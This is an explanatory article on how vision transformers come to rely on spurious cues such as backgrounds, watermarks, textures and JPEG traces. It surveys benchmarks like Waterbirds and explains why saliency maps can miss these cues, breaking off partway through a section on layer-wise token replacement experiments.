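# Spurious cues in vision transformer predictions and why saliency maps can miss them

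## Vision transformers, spurious cues and saliency maps

A vision transformer is a neural network that cuts an image into square patches, turns each patch into a vector, mixes those vectors over a series of layers, and then predicts a class. It learns from images labelled by class, but the labels don't mark which part of each image justifies the class. The network can therefore predict the right class from something unrelated to the object, such as the scenery, a watermark or a camera artefact. The usual check for this is a saliency map, which scores each pixel or patch by its importance to one prediction.

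Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) give an example of the error in *Inside the Visual Mind*. A vision transformer classified an image of a waterbird against a land background as a landbird, with 54% confidence. The researchers then split the model's internal state into properties that a person can name. The four most active were "bird", "water", "tree" and "rock". When they set "tree" and "rock" to zero and left the other two alone, the model's answer changed to waterbird. The bird was the same in both runs, so the wrong answer depended on the model's representation of the land behind it.

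### How a ViT-B/16 turns an image into a class

Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues at Google Research introduced the vision transformer in *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (2020). They adapted the transformer, a design from language processing that works on a sequence of vectors, by using pieces of an image, called patches, in place of words and changing as little else as they could. Research on spurious cues often uses ViT-B/16, the "Base" model with patches 16 pixels wide, which has 12 layers and 86 million parameters.

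The model takes a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels and cuts it into a 14 by 14 grid of 196 patches. Each patch holds 16 × 16 × 3 = 768 numbers, which a trained matrix maps to a vector called the patch token, also of length 768. The model then adds a class token to the start of the sequence. This vector represents no particular part of the image, starts out the same for every image, and is used to gather information from the patches. Finally, the model adds a learned position embedding to each of the 197 tokens, because the layers that follow would otherwise treat the patches as an unordered set.

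Every layer then does two things to the tokens. With $z_\ell$ for the whole set of 197 vectors after layer $\ell$:

$$z'_\ell = \mathrm{MSA}(\mathrm{LN}(z_{\ell-1})) + z_{\ell-1}$$

$$z_\ell = \mathrm{MLP}(\mathrm{LN}(z'_\ell)) + z'_\ell$$

LN, layer normalisation, rescales each vector. MSA, multi-head self-attention, moves information between tokens. The MLP is a small two-layer network that works on each token separately. The plus sign means that a layer adds to a token's vector rather than replacing it, so the class token at the end equals its starting value plus 24 additions, 12 from attention and 12 from MLPs. Researchers call this running sum the residual stream, and *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025) describes it as a "communication channel" that each module reads from and writes to.

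Attention itself runs in 12 parallel copies per layer, called heads. Each head multiplies the tokens by a trained matrix to get three shorter vectors per token, a query $q$, a key $k$ and a value $v$, each of length $D_h = 64$. It then computes

$$A = \mathrm{softmax}\!\left(\frac{qk^\top}{\sqrt{D_h}}\right), \qquad \mathrm{SA}(z) = Av.$$

The entry $A_{ij}$ is the weight that token $i$ gives to token $j$. It is large when the query of $i$ matches the key of $j$, and the weights in each row sum to one. The head's output for token $i$ is the weighted sum of all the value vectors, $\sum_j A_{ij}v_j$. Each value vector $v_j$ is a compressed copy of token $j$'s representation at that layer. After the first layer, that representation includes information from other patches as well as the token's own.

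The model predicts the class from the class token after layer 12. In the fine-tuned model, a single linear layer converts this token into one score per class, called a logit, and the final patch tokens go unused. A strip of lake at the edge of the photograph can therefore affect the prediction only through attention, but this can happen early in the network. Dosovitskiy and colleagues measured how far across the image each head gathers information and found that some heads in the lowest layers already span most of the image. A convolutional network, the older standard for images, combines information from small neighbourhoods in its early layers and from larger areas in deeper ones.

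### Cues, core features and shortcuts

A spurious cue is a feature that predicts the label in the training data but is not part of what the label means. A core feature belongs to the object that the label names. For a waterbird, webbed feet are a core feature and the lake behind it is a spurious cue. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024), a survey from TU Darmstadt, uses the same example to show that this division depends on the task. If the aim were to classify by habitat, the lake would be the relevant feature and the bird's anatomy would be the spurious one.

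The survey also distinguishes correlations that exist in the world, such as waterbirds spending more time near water, from those introduced by data collection. For example, a photographer's signature might appear only on the waterbird pictures. Correlations of this second kind seem easier to remove, but only if someone notices them.

A shortcut is a decision rule that uses a spurious cue and fails when the cue no longer predicts the label. Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) popularised the term "shortcut learning" in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, arguing that many separate failures of deep learning were symptoms of this problem. Their examples include a network that recognised cows on grass but missed them on a beach, and a pneumonia detector that identified the hospital from a metal token on the X-ray and relied on that hospital's pneumonia rate.

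Geirhos and colleagues also built a toy example in which a small network learns to tell stars from moons. In the training images, the stars are always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons are always in the other two corners. The network could therefore classify the images by shape, by location, or by the number of white pixels, since the moons are smaller. It learned to use location. It did very well on new images with the same layout, but its accuracy fell to chance when the researchers broke the link between location and class. An ordinary test set can't be used to distinguish the three rules, because it is a random slice of the same data and all three score well on it.

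The Darmstadt survey collects several explanations for why a network relies on the cue when the core feature is also available. The cue may be easier to learn, or the core feature may be noisier, making the cue the better predictor in the data at hand. *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (2026) studies an extreme case, bird images in which class and background match perfectly, so the training labels give no basis for preferring the bird.

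One further distinction matters throughout. A model encodes a cue if the cue can be read from its internal state. It relies on the cue if changing the cue changes the output. A network pre-trained on a thousand kinds of object will very likely encode water, since it needs water to recognise boats and piers, and it may still ignore water when it classifies birds. Wang and Lu (2026), in *Inference Dynamics*, put reliance into a formula. Let $x$ be the image, $x^{\setminus q}$ the same image without the cue $q$, and $z_c$ the logit of the class that the model predicted. Then

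$$\Delta_q(x) = z_c(x) - z_c(x^{\setminus q}),$$

and a positive value means that the model relies on $q$ for this prediction. The predicted class need not flip: a background can supply a good part of the score for "waterbird" in a picture where the bird alone would have sufficed.

The formula requires removing the cue cleanly, which is easy for a pasted background but much harder for lighting. A cruder test is to show the model the object and the cue separately. *Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026) uses one set of test images with the object on a blank average background and another with only the cue. High accuracy on the cue-only images means that the model can classify them from the cue alone, whatever else it has learned.

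### Waterbirds and worst-group accuracy

Most of these measurements need images in which the researcher controls the cue. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) built such a dataset, Waterbirds, in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*. They took bird photographs that come with a pixel-level outline of each bird, and labelled seabirds and waterfowl (such as gulls, puffins and mallards) as waterbirds and all other species as landbirds. They then cut out each bird and pasted it onto a water scene (ocean or natural lake) or a land scene (bamboo or broadleaf forest). In the training set, 95% of waterbirds appear on water scenes and 95% of landbirds on land scenes, and the remaining 5% of each class appear on the opposite type of scene.

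Two classes and two backgrounds make four groups of very unequal size. Of the 4,795 training images, 56 show a waterbird on land. The 95/5 rule implies that there are about 1,100 waterbirds and 3,700 landbirds, and that about 180 of the landbirds are in front of water. A model that classified only the background would get 95% of the training images right.

Worst-group accuracy is the accuracy on whichever of the four groups the model handles worst. Some invented counts show why it is needed. Suppose that a model classifies 1,000 images, mixed in roughly the proportions of the training set:

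| Group | Images | Correct | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Landbird on land | 730 | 726 | 99.5% |
| Landbird on water | 40 | 36 | 90.0% |
| Waterbird on water | 220 | 209 | 95.0% |
| Waterbird on land | 10 | 4 | 40.0% |
| All images | 1,000 | 975 | 97.5% |

The average accuracy is 97.5% and the worst-group accuracy is 40%. If the model had missed all ten waterbirds on land, the average would still have been 97.1%. Ten images are also far too few to estimate the group's accuracy reliably, which is why Sagawa and colleagues split each class evenly between land and water in the validation and test sets. *Group Distributionally Robust Knowledge Distillation* (2023) reports that these sets contain 1,199 and 5,794 images, respectively. Sagawa and colleagues weight the groups by their training proportions when they report an average, so the table's arithmetic also applies to their figures.

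The real numbers are similar to the invented ones. In tests, ResNet-50, a standard convolutional network, reached 97.3% accuracy on average but only 60.0% on the worst group. It made no errors on the training images in any group, so the failure appeared only on new images.

Architecture alone does not determine how robust a vision transformer is to spurious correlations. In *Are Vision Transformers Robust to Spurious Correlations?*, Ghosal, Ming and Li (2022) fine-tuned a ViT-B/16 on Waterbirds and measured an average accuracy of 96.75% and a worst-group accuracy of 89.3%. DeiT-B/16, which has the same architecture, reached only 85.9% and 44.6%. The ViT model was pre-trained on 12.8 million images, and the DeiT model on 1.3 million with different data augmentation.

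A low worst-group score is good evidence of a shortcut, but it can have other causes, such as labelling errors. *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* (2025) reports that three species labelled "waterbird" in the Waterbirds dataset are really landbirds, so a model that classifies them correctly loses points. Computing the score also requires group labels, so someone must first suspect that the model uses the background and then record the background of every image.

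### The saliency check

Outside such benchmarks, auditors seldom have group labels, and saliency maps seem to make them unnecessary. A saliency map gives each pixel or patch a score for its importance to one predicted class in one image. Depending on the method, the scores come from gradients, attention weights or covering up parts of the image. Software overlays them on the image as a heatmap. The auditor passes the model if the bright region is on the bird and reports a shortcut if it is on the lake.

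Ghosal and colleagues reasoned in this way when they asked why their better models were robust. They found that the patches receiving the most attention lay on claws, beaks and plumage, and took this as a sign that attention guides the model to the parts of the image that matter for the label. Researchers still use saliency maps to audit models, in more automated forms. *Discovery and Spatial Characterisation of Multiple Shortcut Groups* (2026) describes methods that measure the overlap between the audited model's map and the map of a second model trained to predict the shortcut.

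Checking heatmaps for spurious cues earned its reputation by exposing a real one. *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2019) compared two classifiers on PASCAL VOC 2007, a standard set of 9,963 photographs. Both had excellent test accuracy on horses. The deep neural network's heatmap was brightest on the horse and rider. The heatmap for the other, an older type of classifier built on Fisher vectors, was brightest in the lower left corner, where about a fifth of the horse pictures had a source tag that nobody had noticed before. To test whether the older classifier relied on the tag, Lapuschkin and colleagues cut it out, which markedly lowered that classifier's "horse" score and left the neural network's almost unchanged. Pasting the tag onto a picture of a Ferrari changed the older classifier's answer from car to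 horse.

Models that rely on spurious cues are called "Clever Hans" predictors, after a horse that seemed to understand human language. Hans had learned to read the faces of the people who questioned him, and could not answer when he could not see them. Psychologists used the name for this kind of unintended cue before it became common in machine learning.

In the same work, the neural network whose horse heatmaps looked sound also had a shortcut. It took square inputs, so the software padded the pictures at their borders, and for aeroplanes the padding was mostly plain blue. The network learned to use that border as a sign of an aeroplane. Lapuschkin and colleagues missed this when they inspected heatmaps for all 20 classes by eye. They found the cue only when they had a program cluster the heatmaps of the whole dataset, and they confirmed it by changing the padding, which strongly affected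 the network's output.

In both cases, the heatmap suggested what the model might be relying on, and changing the image settled the question. *Interpretable and Testable Vision Features via Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) sets the same standard for explanations in general. To show that a feature causes a prediction, one has to manipulate the feature and get the predicted change in the output. This tests the explanation's faithfulness, meaning how well it matches what actually changes the model's output. An auditor who only checks that the heatmap highlights the bird has not tested faithfulness.

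A tag in the corner is also about the easiest cue for a heatmap to expose, since it is small and well away from the horse. A colour tint over the whole photograph has no region of its own to highlight. If attention has already copied information about the land background into the bird's patch tokens, the map might highlight the bird even though the model is using the background. When a map highlights the object, how often would the model still change its answer if the background changed?

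## Which spurious cues vision transformers rely on

Ghosal and colleagues measured how often a new background changes a model's prediction. They made 11,788 pairs of pictures, each showing the same bird on a water scene and on a land scene, and looked at the pairs where the model classified the first picture correctly. ViT-B/16 predicted the same class for the second picture 93.9% of the time, and DeiT-B/16 only 71.9%. Other spurious cues include objects that tend to appear with the class, watermarks, the object's texture, and invisible traces of JPEG compression.

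### Why training produces shortcuts

A classifier learns by adjusting its weights to lower a loss, usually the cross-entropy $-\log p(y \mid x)$, where $p(y \mid x)$ is the probability that the model gives to the correct label $y$ for image $x$. This loss depends only on that probability, so using a lake in the background to identify a waterbird lowers the loss as much as using the bird's webbed foot, if both raise the probability by the same amount.

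Park, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Early Cue Precision Shapes Visual Shortcut Learning in Controlled Cue-Manipulation Benchmarks*, put a number on what a cue has to offer. Suppose that there are $K$ equally common classes, each with its own texture, and that an image has the texture of its class with probability $p$ and a random other texture the rest of the time. The texture $T$ then carries this many bits of information about the label $Y$:

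$$I(Y;T) = \log_2 K - h(p) - (1-p)\log_2(K-1)$$

Here $h(p) = -p\log_2 p - (1-p)\log_2(1-p)$ is the uncertainty, in bits, about whether the texture matches the class.

$I(Y;T)$ is also the most, in bits, that a model can lower its average loss by using the texture alone. With ten classes, this maximum is 0 bits at $p = 0.1$, 1.7 bits at $p = 0.75$ and 3.3 bits at $p = 1$. At $p = 1$, the texture alone can bring the loss to zero, so learning the object's shape can't lower it further.

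Park and colleagues tested this on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes, by laying a texture over each picture. They kept seven image representations fixed, three of them from vision transformers, and trained only a simple classifier on top. The results, averaged over the seven, were:

| How often the texture matched the class in training | Accuracy on similar test images | Accuracy when texture and object conflict | Answers that follow the texture in a conflict |
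|---|---|---|---|
| 10% (chance) | 57.9% | 56.9% | 4.9% |
| 50% | 84.0% | 50.8% | 18.3% |
| 75% | 91.3% | 44.9% | 29.3% |
| 100% | 100.0% | 11.4% | 85.5% |

The first row shows that the fixed representations encoded the object well enough for moderate accuracy. In the last row, the classifier made little use of that information because the cue predicted the label perfectly. Ordinary test accuracy rose with each row, while the models got worse at recognising the object. Most of that decline came between 75% and 100%, which suggests that a fair number of exceptions in the training data can prevent much of it.

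*Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* points out that when a spurious correlation has few exceptions, a large model may memorise them instead of learning the core feature. Waterbirds has only about 240 exceptions, few enough for a network the size of ViT-B/16 to memorise individually.

Vision transformers also learn the exceptions last. When Ghosal and colleagues fine-tuned ViT-S/16, a smaller vision transformer, on Waterbirds, its average training loss was close to zero after 20 passes through the data, but the loss on the exceptions took 40 passes to level off. Longer training helped, as accuracy on new exceptions kept improving until about pass 50, some 20 passes after average accuracy had stopped rising. Suhail and Sethi (2025), in *Shortcut Learning Susceptibility in Vision Classifiers*, found the opposite when a cue matched the label in every training image.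 The longer they trained their models, the worse the models did without the cue. This makes sense because their training data had no exceptions to learn from.

Training a model first on data where a spurious cue is uninformative doesn't protect it for long either. Park and colleagues trained two convolutional networks on CIFAR-10 with an uninformative texture, and these reached 30.5% accuracy on conflicting images. A single pass through data with a perfectly predictive texture cut their accuracy to 4.7%.

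### Backgrounds

The largest controlled test of how backgrounds affect vision transformers uses CLIP, a type of model that learns to match images with captions and classifies an image by choosing the class name that fits it best. In *Concept Regions Matter*, Agarwal, Karanam and Gandhi (2025) took 50 photographs from each of 33 classes and used an image-editing model to place each object in 20 settings, such as a beach, a railway track and a kitchen. The accuracy of CLIP's ViT-B/16 was on average 23.8 percentage points lower than on the original photographs. The drop ranged from almost nothing for some classes to more than 50 points for others. The full dataset, COVAR, also varies scale, viewpoint and position, and has 396,000 images.

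The background may not explain the whole drop, because the editing model may also have altered the object. Agarwal and colleagues tried to sort the errors by cause. They grouped patches with similar tokens into clusters, blocked all attention to one cluster at every layer, and measured how much the match between the image and the class name fell. They attributed an error to the background if the clusters that mattered most lay mainly outside the object's outline.

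By this count, the background caused 15.6% of ViT-B/16's errors on the edited images, compared with 9.1% on ordinary photographs. Confusion between similar classes, such as two species of ape, was far more common. When the researchers shrank the object, the background's share rose to 33.9%.

They also used the method to criticise CounterAnimals, an earlier benchmark that uses the accuracy gap between an easy and a hard set of animal photographs to measure the effect of the background. ViT-B/16 misclassified 32.1% of the easy set and 46.6% of the hard set, but the share of background-driven errors was almost the same in both, at 6.2% and 7.3%. The gap must come mostly from something else, such as pose or viewpoint.

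These shares may be too low, though. A model can fail to label a swan in a kitchen correctly because the water that usually raises the "swan" score is missing, and no region of the picture will show that absence.

Agarwal and colleagues tested 18 CLIP variants and concluded that smaller patches reduce reliance on the background, but their figures only partly support this. Among models trained on the DataComp-1B dataset, the background-driven share on edited images was 23.6% with 32-pixel-wide patches and 14.2% with 16-pixel-wide patches. For OpenAI's models, the share was slightly higher with the smaller patches, at 15.6% compared with 14.0%. Smaller patches helped in both families when the object was small.

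### Co-occurring objects and the searches of ImageNet

COVAR's designers chose the backgrounds in advance. Researchers have also searched ImageNet, the photograph collection behind most image classifiers, for cues that nobody has thought of. Its usual version, ImageNet-1k, has about 1.3 million training images in 1,000 classes, and the larger ImageNet-21k has about 21,000 classes.

In *Salient ImageNet*, Singla and Feizi (2021) searched 232 classes for spurious cues. They used a convolutional network trained to resist small malicious changes to its input, because neurons in such networks tend to respond to things people can recognise. For each class, they picked the five neurons in the second-to-last layer that contributed most to the class's score, and showed crowd workers the images that activated each neuron most strongly. The workers judged whether each neuron responded to the object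 or to something else. They marked 160 of the 1,160 neurons as spurious, and 93 classes had at least one spurious neuron.

Singla and Feizi then added noise to the spurious or the core regions and measured the loss of accuracy in four ordinary convolutional networks. None of the four was clearly more sensitive to noise in the core regions than in the spurious ones. In the class "drake", noise on any one of the spurious features reduced a ResNet-50's accuracy by more than 40%, while noise on a core feature reduced it by less than 5%. They did not test transformers in this way.

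In *Spurious Features Everywhere*, Neuhaus, Augustin and colleagues (2022) covered all 1,000 classes and set a stricter standard by looking for harmful cues, which trigger the class even when the object is absent. For each class $k$, they split the logit into a constant and a sum of components, $z_k(x) = c_k + \sum_l \alpha_{k,l}(x)$, where each component captures one way the training images of that class vary. One person inspected ten components per class, which took about 13 hours in total, and a second person checked the results. This left 322 harmful cues in 233 classes, including bird feeders for "hummingbird", graffiti for "freight car", eucalyptus for "koala" and a jet of water for "fireboat". A feeder is plainly visible in only about 15% of the hummingbird training images, so a cue can be harmful without appearing in most images of its class.

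Neuhaus and colleagues chose 100 of these cues and, for each, collected 75 real photographs that show the cue without the object. They score a model by how often it gives the class a higher probability for a real image of the class than for a cue-only image. A ViT-B trained on ImageNet-1k scored 0.850 on average, so in about 15% of such pairs it gave the higher probability to the cue-only image, such as a feeder with no hummingbird.

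*Discovering Bugs in Vision Models using Off-the-shelf Image Generation and Captioning* (Wiles, Albuquerque and Gowal, 2022) tests models on generated images instead of collected ones. A ResNet-50 mistook a generated fly for a bee 0.0014% of the time, and 0.72% of the time when the fly sat on a flower. The error was about 500 times as frequent with the flower, but still rare. The method also produced 9,536 images that a ViT-B/16 misclassified, though not all of these errors come from spurious cues.

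More recent searches need less human labour. *Token-Based Detection of Spurious Correlations in Vision Transformers* (2025) finds influential patches by discarding tokens. *"World Knowledge" in the Weights* (2026) searches a ViT-B/16 for concepts that strongly affect a class but rarely occur with it. It reports spurious cues for "freight car" and "hummingbird", two of the classes in which Neuhaus and colleagues had found them with a convolutional network. *SpurLens* (2025) extends the search to language models that take images as input, and finds that they are also highly susceptible to spurious cues. It can only evaluate cues that appear often enough in the available images.

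### Watermarks, text and properties of the object

*MiMu* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) compared watermarks with backgrounds as spurious cues by training transformers on versions of ImageNet-9, a set of nine broad classes. Some versions had only the object, while others added the background, a watermark or both. On test images with mismatched cues, the models trained with backgrounds did worst, those trained with watermarks did fairly well, and those trained with both fell in between.

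Watermarks can still mislead vision transformers. Zhao and colleagues varied the font, size and position of their watermarks, which makes a cue harder to learn. Suhail and Sethi used a mark that was very easy to learn, a white square of 4 by 4 pixels whose position depended on the class. Their small vision transformers were almost perfect with the square present and much worse without it. Similar marks occur in real hospital images, and *Spurious Attention Heads in Vision Transformers* (2026) traces a bias towards annotations on chest X-rays to individual attention heads.

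Other cues, such as texture, are part of the object and lie inside its outline. In a test with four shapes and four textures, Park and colleagues trained a small vision transformer to name the shape in images where the texture nearly always predicted it. The model was right on every image that followed this pattern and on 3.8% of those that broke it. In 93.7% of the images that broke it, the model named the shape associated with the texture.

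Photographs of people raise the same problem. Ghosal and colleagues trained models to detect grey hair in celebrity portraits. Of the 4,010 grey-haired people in the training set, 3,208 were men. ViT-B/16 reached 97.4% accuracy on average and 94.1% on its worst group. The much smaller ViT-Ti/16 averaged 96.7% but reached only 88.6% on its worst group. Singla and Feizi warn that their search might miss cues such as gender, because no separate region of the image contains them.

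### Traces of compression and the camera

In *Invisible Shortcuts*, Stojnić, Ramos and colleagues (2026) studied cues that people can't see and that aren't confined to any region of the image. JPEG compression discards fine detail to save space, and its settings include the quality level and chroma subsampling, which controls how coarsely the file stores colour. If photographs of some classes tend to come from sources with particular settings, the traces those settings leave in the image predict the label.

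To measure the association in ImageNet, Stojnić and colleagues used Cramér's V:

$$V = \sqrt{\frac{\chi^2}{n\,\min(r-1,\,c-1)}}$$

Here $n$ is the number of images, $r$ the number of classes, $c$ the number of JPEG settings, and $\chi^2$ measures how far the counts depart from those expected if class and setting were unrelated. The value runs from 0 for no association to 1 for a perfect one. It was 0.047 in ImageNet-1k and 0.067 in ImageNet-21k. Both are low, and chance alone would give about 0.03 and 0.04 in datasets of these sizes, so uncorrected values overstate the association. The value for ImageNet-21k is still higher after allowing for this.

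The researchers measured encoding and reliance separately. For encoding, they trained a linear classifier to predict the JPEG setting from the model's frozen representation. For reliance, they classified each test image by the labels of the training images with the most similar representations, and did so twice. The first time, the test image shared its JPEG setting with the training images of its own class, and all others had a different setting. The second time, it shared its setting with the wrong classes instead. The distraction score is the difference between the two accuracies:

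$$\Delta_p = \left|A_{\text{pos-same}} - A_{\text{neg-same}}\right|$$

A model gets a score of zero if it ignores compression. A similar score for cameras, $\Delta_a = |R_{\text{same}} - R_{\text{diff}}|$, is based on how often the model finds a matching picture taken with a different type of camera from the query. $R_{\text{same}}$ is its success rate when the wrong candidates come from the same type of camera as the query, and $R_{\text{diff}}$ is its success rate when they come from a different type.

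Stojnić and colleagues first compared released models, including ViT and two other transformer designs, Swin and FlexiViT. Models pre-trained on ImageNet-21k encoded JPEG settings more strongly and had higher distraction scores than those pre-trained on ImageNet-1k. The two datasets differ in many ways besides JPEG settings, so this comparison can't establish the cause.

The controlled experiment is more convincing. The researchers randomly assigned one of 22 JPEG settings to each ImageNet-1k class. They recompressed every image, using its class's setting with a chosen probability and a random setting otherwise. In the main results, which are for ResNet-50, the network encoded the settings more strongly and its distraction score increased as the probability rose. With strong associations, its accuracy fell on the original test images but rose on test images recompressed by the same rule.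 It also encoded resizing and camera make better, neither of which was tied to the labels. The supplement reports the same experiment with ViT-S/16 and ViT-B/16, and both became more sensitive in the same way.

Camera settings also correlate with subject matter. In about 40 million captioned web images, pictures of football were taken at longer focal lengths than pictures of plots of land, and exposure times differed between birds and kitchens. Stojnić and colleagues drew three training sets from this collection, in which the association between camera settings and subject matter was 0.166, 0.255 and 0.396. ResNet-50 models trained on the set with the strongest association had the highest distraction scores, and the supplement reports consistent results for a ViT-S/16.

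A ResNet-50 trained on unmodified ImageNet-1k had a distraction score of 2.7 points for JPEG settings, 4.2 for resizing and 3.5 for camera type. These effects are modest, given that the test arranges the traces in every image to either help or mislead the model.

Random changes to the training images reduced the three scores further. When the researchers added colour changes, greyscale conversion and blur to the usual training recipe, the scores fell to 1.4, 1.8 and 1.6, and accuracy fell from 78.2% to 77.3%. Blur alone reduced sensitivity to processing traces but had little effect on sensitivity to camera traces. These augmentation results are all for ResNet-50. For models that are already trained, the researchers fitted a linear layer that removes JPEG information from the representation, which lowered sensitivity in a supervised ViT too. The sensitivity can be useful, since the models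 trained on strong JPEG associations were better at detecting AI-generated images.

### Transformers compared with convolutional networks

In 2022, Ghosal and colleagues found that the answer depended on pre-training. They compared vision transformers with BiT, a family of convolutional networks based on ResNet, after fine-tuning both on Waterbirds:

| Pre-training data | Model | Parameters | Worst-group accuracy | Same answer after a background swap |
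|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-21k | ViT-B/16 | 86 million | 89.3% | 93.9% |
| ImageNet-21k | BiT-M-R50x3 | 211 million | 80.5% | 92.9% |
| ImageNet-1k | DeiT-B/16 | 86 million | 44.6% | 71.9% |
| ImageNet-1k | BiT-S-R50x3 | 211 million | 60.3% | 77.8% |
| ImageNet-1k | BiT-S-R101x1 | 43 million | 64.9% | 80.8% |

The transformer was ahead with the larger dataset but well behind with the smaller one. Ghosal and colleagues attribute the advantage to the transformer learning better from the exceptions. When they removed 90% of the waterbirds on land from the training set, a BiT model fell to near chance on its worst group, while ViT-S/16 declined more slowly. The advantage may be smaller than these results suggest, since the best transformer and the best convolutional network differed by only one point on swapped backgrounds (last column).

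Evidence from small models without pre-training is mixed. Suhail and Sethi found that vision transformers relied on the white square most and convolutional networks least on all four of their datasets. But the cue was the square's position, and vision transformers receive each patch's position as part of their input, so this cue may have been unusually easy for them to use. Park and colleagues found the reverse with textured digits. After training with a perfectly predictive texture, a small attention model was right on 48.0% of images where the texture and digit conflicted, compared with 3.2% for a small convolutional network. In their test with four shapes, both kinds of model failed almost completely.

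On the cue-only photographs of Neuhaus and colleagues, among models trained only on ImageNet-1k, ViT-B scored 0.850 and ConvNeXt-L, a modern convolutional network, scored 0.803. Pre-training on ImageNet-21k improved the scores to 0.917 and 0.910, nearly closing the gap. One likely reason for the improvement is that the larger dataset has separate classes for feeders, flags and eucalyptus, which gives the model a better label for them than "hummingbird", "flagpole" or "koala". The ImageNet-1k comparison may overstate the transformer's advantage, because Neuhaus and colleagues kept only photographs that had fooled at least two of four classifiers, all of which were convolutional.

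More training data does not by itself stop models from relying on spurious cues. A larger CLIP transformer trained on two billion captioned web images scored 0.912, no better than the ViT-B pre-trained on ImageNet-21k. The training method may also matter. Stojnić and colleagues report that the DINO models, which learn without labels or captions by matching different views of the same image, are less sensitive to compression and camera traces than models trained with labels or captions. They are still somewhat sensitive, because two views of one photograph share the same traces. DINOv2 training also uses the colour changes, greyscale and blur that lowered ResNet-50's distraction scores, so its robustness could come from this augmentation as much as from the absence of labels.

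## How a cue spreads from its patches to the prediction

When ViT-B/16 receives a picture of a waterbird on a lake, at first only the tokens for the lake patches contain information about the lake. Attention then copies that information to other tokens, including the class token and the tokens for the bird patches.

### How attention copies the background

Let $B$ be the set of patches that show the background. The weighted sum that an attention head computes for token $i$ then splits into two parts:

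$$\sum_j A_{ij}v_j = \sum_{j \in B} A_{ij}v_j + \sum_{j \notin B} A_{ij}v_j$$

In the first layer, only the sum over $B$ contains information about the lake. If token $i$ is the class token, the head adds this information directly to the vector that the classifier uses. If token $i$ is a patch on the bird's wing, the head adds some of the information to the wing's token, and the class token can get it from there in the next layer. The background also has a less direct effect, because more attention weight on a patch of water leaves less for the bird.

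Attention doesn't delete the original, so the lake's tokens can go on representing the lake after other tokens have received a copy.

Some vision transformers have no class token and classify the image from the average of the final patch tokens. In these models, the lake's tokens reach the classifier directly. If the lake covers 150 of the 196 patches, its tokens are about three quarters of the tokens averaged.

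Because of this copying, a token's position in a late layer is a poor guide to what the token represents. *Causal Interpretation of Sparse Autoencoder Features in Vision* (Han, Kim and Kwak, 2025) showed this for CLIP vision transformers, using features found by a sparse autoencoder, a small network that rewrites a token's vector as a few active features from a large dictionary. Researchers usually interpret such a feature by looking at the patches where it is most active. Han and colleagues traced the activation back to the input patches that caused it, which were often not the patches where the feature was most active. One feature seemed to respond to an open mouth, but its activation also depended on the eyes and nose being visible.

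Information about the object spreads into the background as well. Shi, Yu and Yang (2026), in *Vision Transformers Need More Than Registers*, compared each final patch token of a ViT-B/16 with the class token by cosine similarity. The most similar patches were mostly in the background. They then masked patches in the input image and reran the model. Masking more than half of the patches, starting with the most similar, did not reduce accuracy and sometimes raised it slightly. Masking the 70% that were least similar reduced it by up to 60%.

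So the model hardly needed the pixels of those background patches, yet their final tokens resembled the vector it uses to predict the class. Shi and colleagues conclude that attention had spread information about the object into the background. They also trained a smaller model, ViT-Small, with attention restricted to small windows in every layer. The most similar patch then fell inside the object's bounding box in 59.8% of images, up from 50.1%, but accuracy dropped from 72.3% to 63.9%. They call the behaviour a shortcut, but a model that doesn't need the background's pixels is not relying on a spurious cue in them.

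### Replacing the background's tokens layer by layer

Wang and Lu fine-tuned a ViT-B/16 on Waterbirds. They then changed the lake's own tokens at different depths and measured the output to find how deep into the network those tokens still control the prediction.

They ran the model on each picture and on a copy with the same bird in the same place but the opposite type of background. They kept a pair only if the new background lowered the logit of the originally predicted class by at least 0.5, so the results describe pictures in which the cue matters. About half of the usable pairs in their main experiments passed this test.

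Next, they paused the first run after layer $\ell$ and replaced the tokens of all background patches with the tokens from the same positions in the second run. A patch counted as background if the background filled at least a quarter of it. They left the class token and the other patch tokens unchanged, then ran the remaining layers as usual. Wang and Lu repeated this at 13 points, once after the patch embedding and once after each of the 12 layers, always starting from the two unmodified runs.

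The withdrawability score compares the effect of this replacement with the effect of changing the background in the image itself:

$$W_\ell = \frac{z_c(x) - \tilde z_{\ell,c}}{z_c(x) - z_c(x^{\setminus q})}$$

The denominator is the reliance measure $\Delta_q(x)$, with the copy on the new background as $x^{\setminus q}$. The term $\tilde z_{\ell,c}$ is the logit after the replacement at layer $\ell$. A score of 1 means that replacing the tokens had the full effect of changing the background, and a score of 0 means it had no effect.

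Suppose that the "waterbird" logit is 6.0 on the lake and 2.0 on land, so the lake contributes 4.0. If replacing the lake's tokens after layer 3 gives a logit of 2.4, the score is $(6.0 - 2.4)/4.0 = 0.90$. With invented results for some later layers, the picture might look like this:

| Background tokens replaced after | "Waterbird" logit | Withdrawability |
|---|---|---|
| Layer 3 | 2.4 | 0.90 |
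| Layer 6 | 4.4 | 0.40 |
| Layer 7 | 5.4 | 0.15 |
| Layer 8 | 5.6 | 0.10 |
| Layer 9 | 5.8 | 0.05 |

Wang and Lu call it "lock-in" when the score stays at or below 0.20 for three measurement points in a row. In this example, lock-in begins at layer 7. From that layer on, replacing every token on the lake leaves most of the lake's contribution in place.

The second score, locality, measures where the two runs differ. Let $h_\ell^+(u)$ and $h_\ell^-(u)$ be the vectors of token $u$ after layer $\ell$ in the first and second run. Then

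$$a_\ell(u) = \lVert h_\ell^+(u) - h_\ell^-(u) \rVert_2, \qquad L_\ell = \frac{\sum_{u \in B} a_\ell(u)}{\sum_u a_\ell(u)}.$$

The denominator sums over all tokens, including the class token. If the differences add up to 90 on the background patches and 10 elsewhere, locality is 0.90. Locality falls as the difference spreads to the bird's tokens and the class token. It doesn't show whether the model uses any of these differences, so Wang and Lu also measured withdrawability.

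### When the background's own tokens lose control

Wang and Lu repeated the experiment with a ResNet-50 and on three other datasets. UrbanCars has pictures of cars with two spurious cues, the background and a second object. Spawrious has generated pictures of dogs in six environments, and ImageNet-9 combines objects with different backgrounds.

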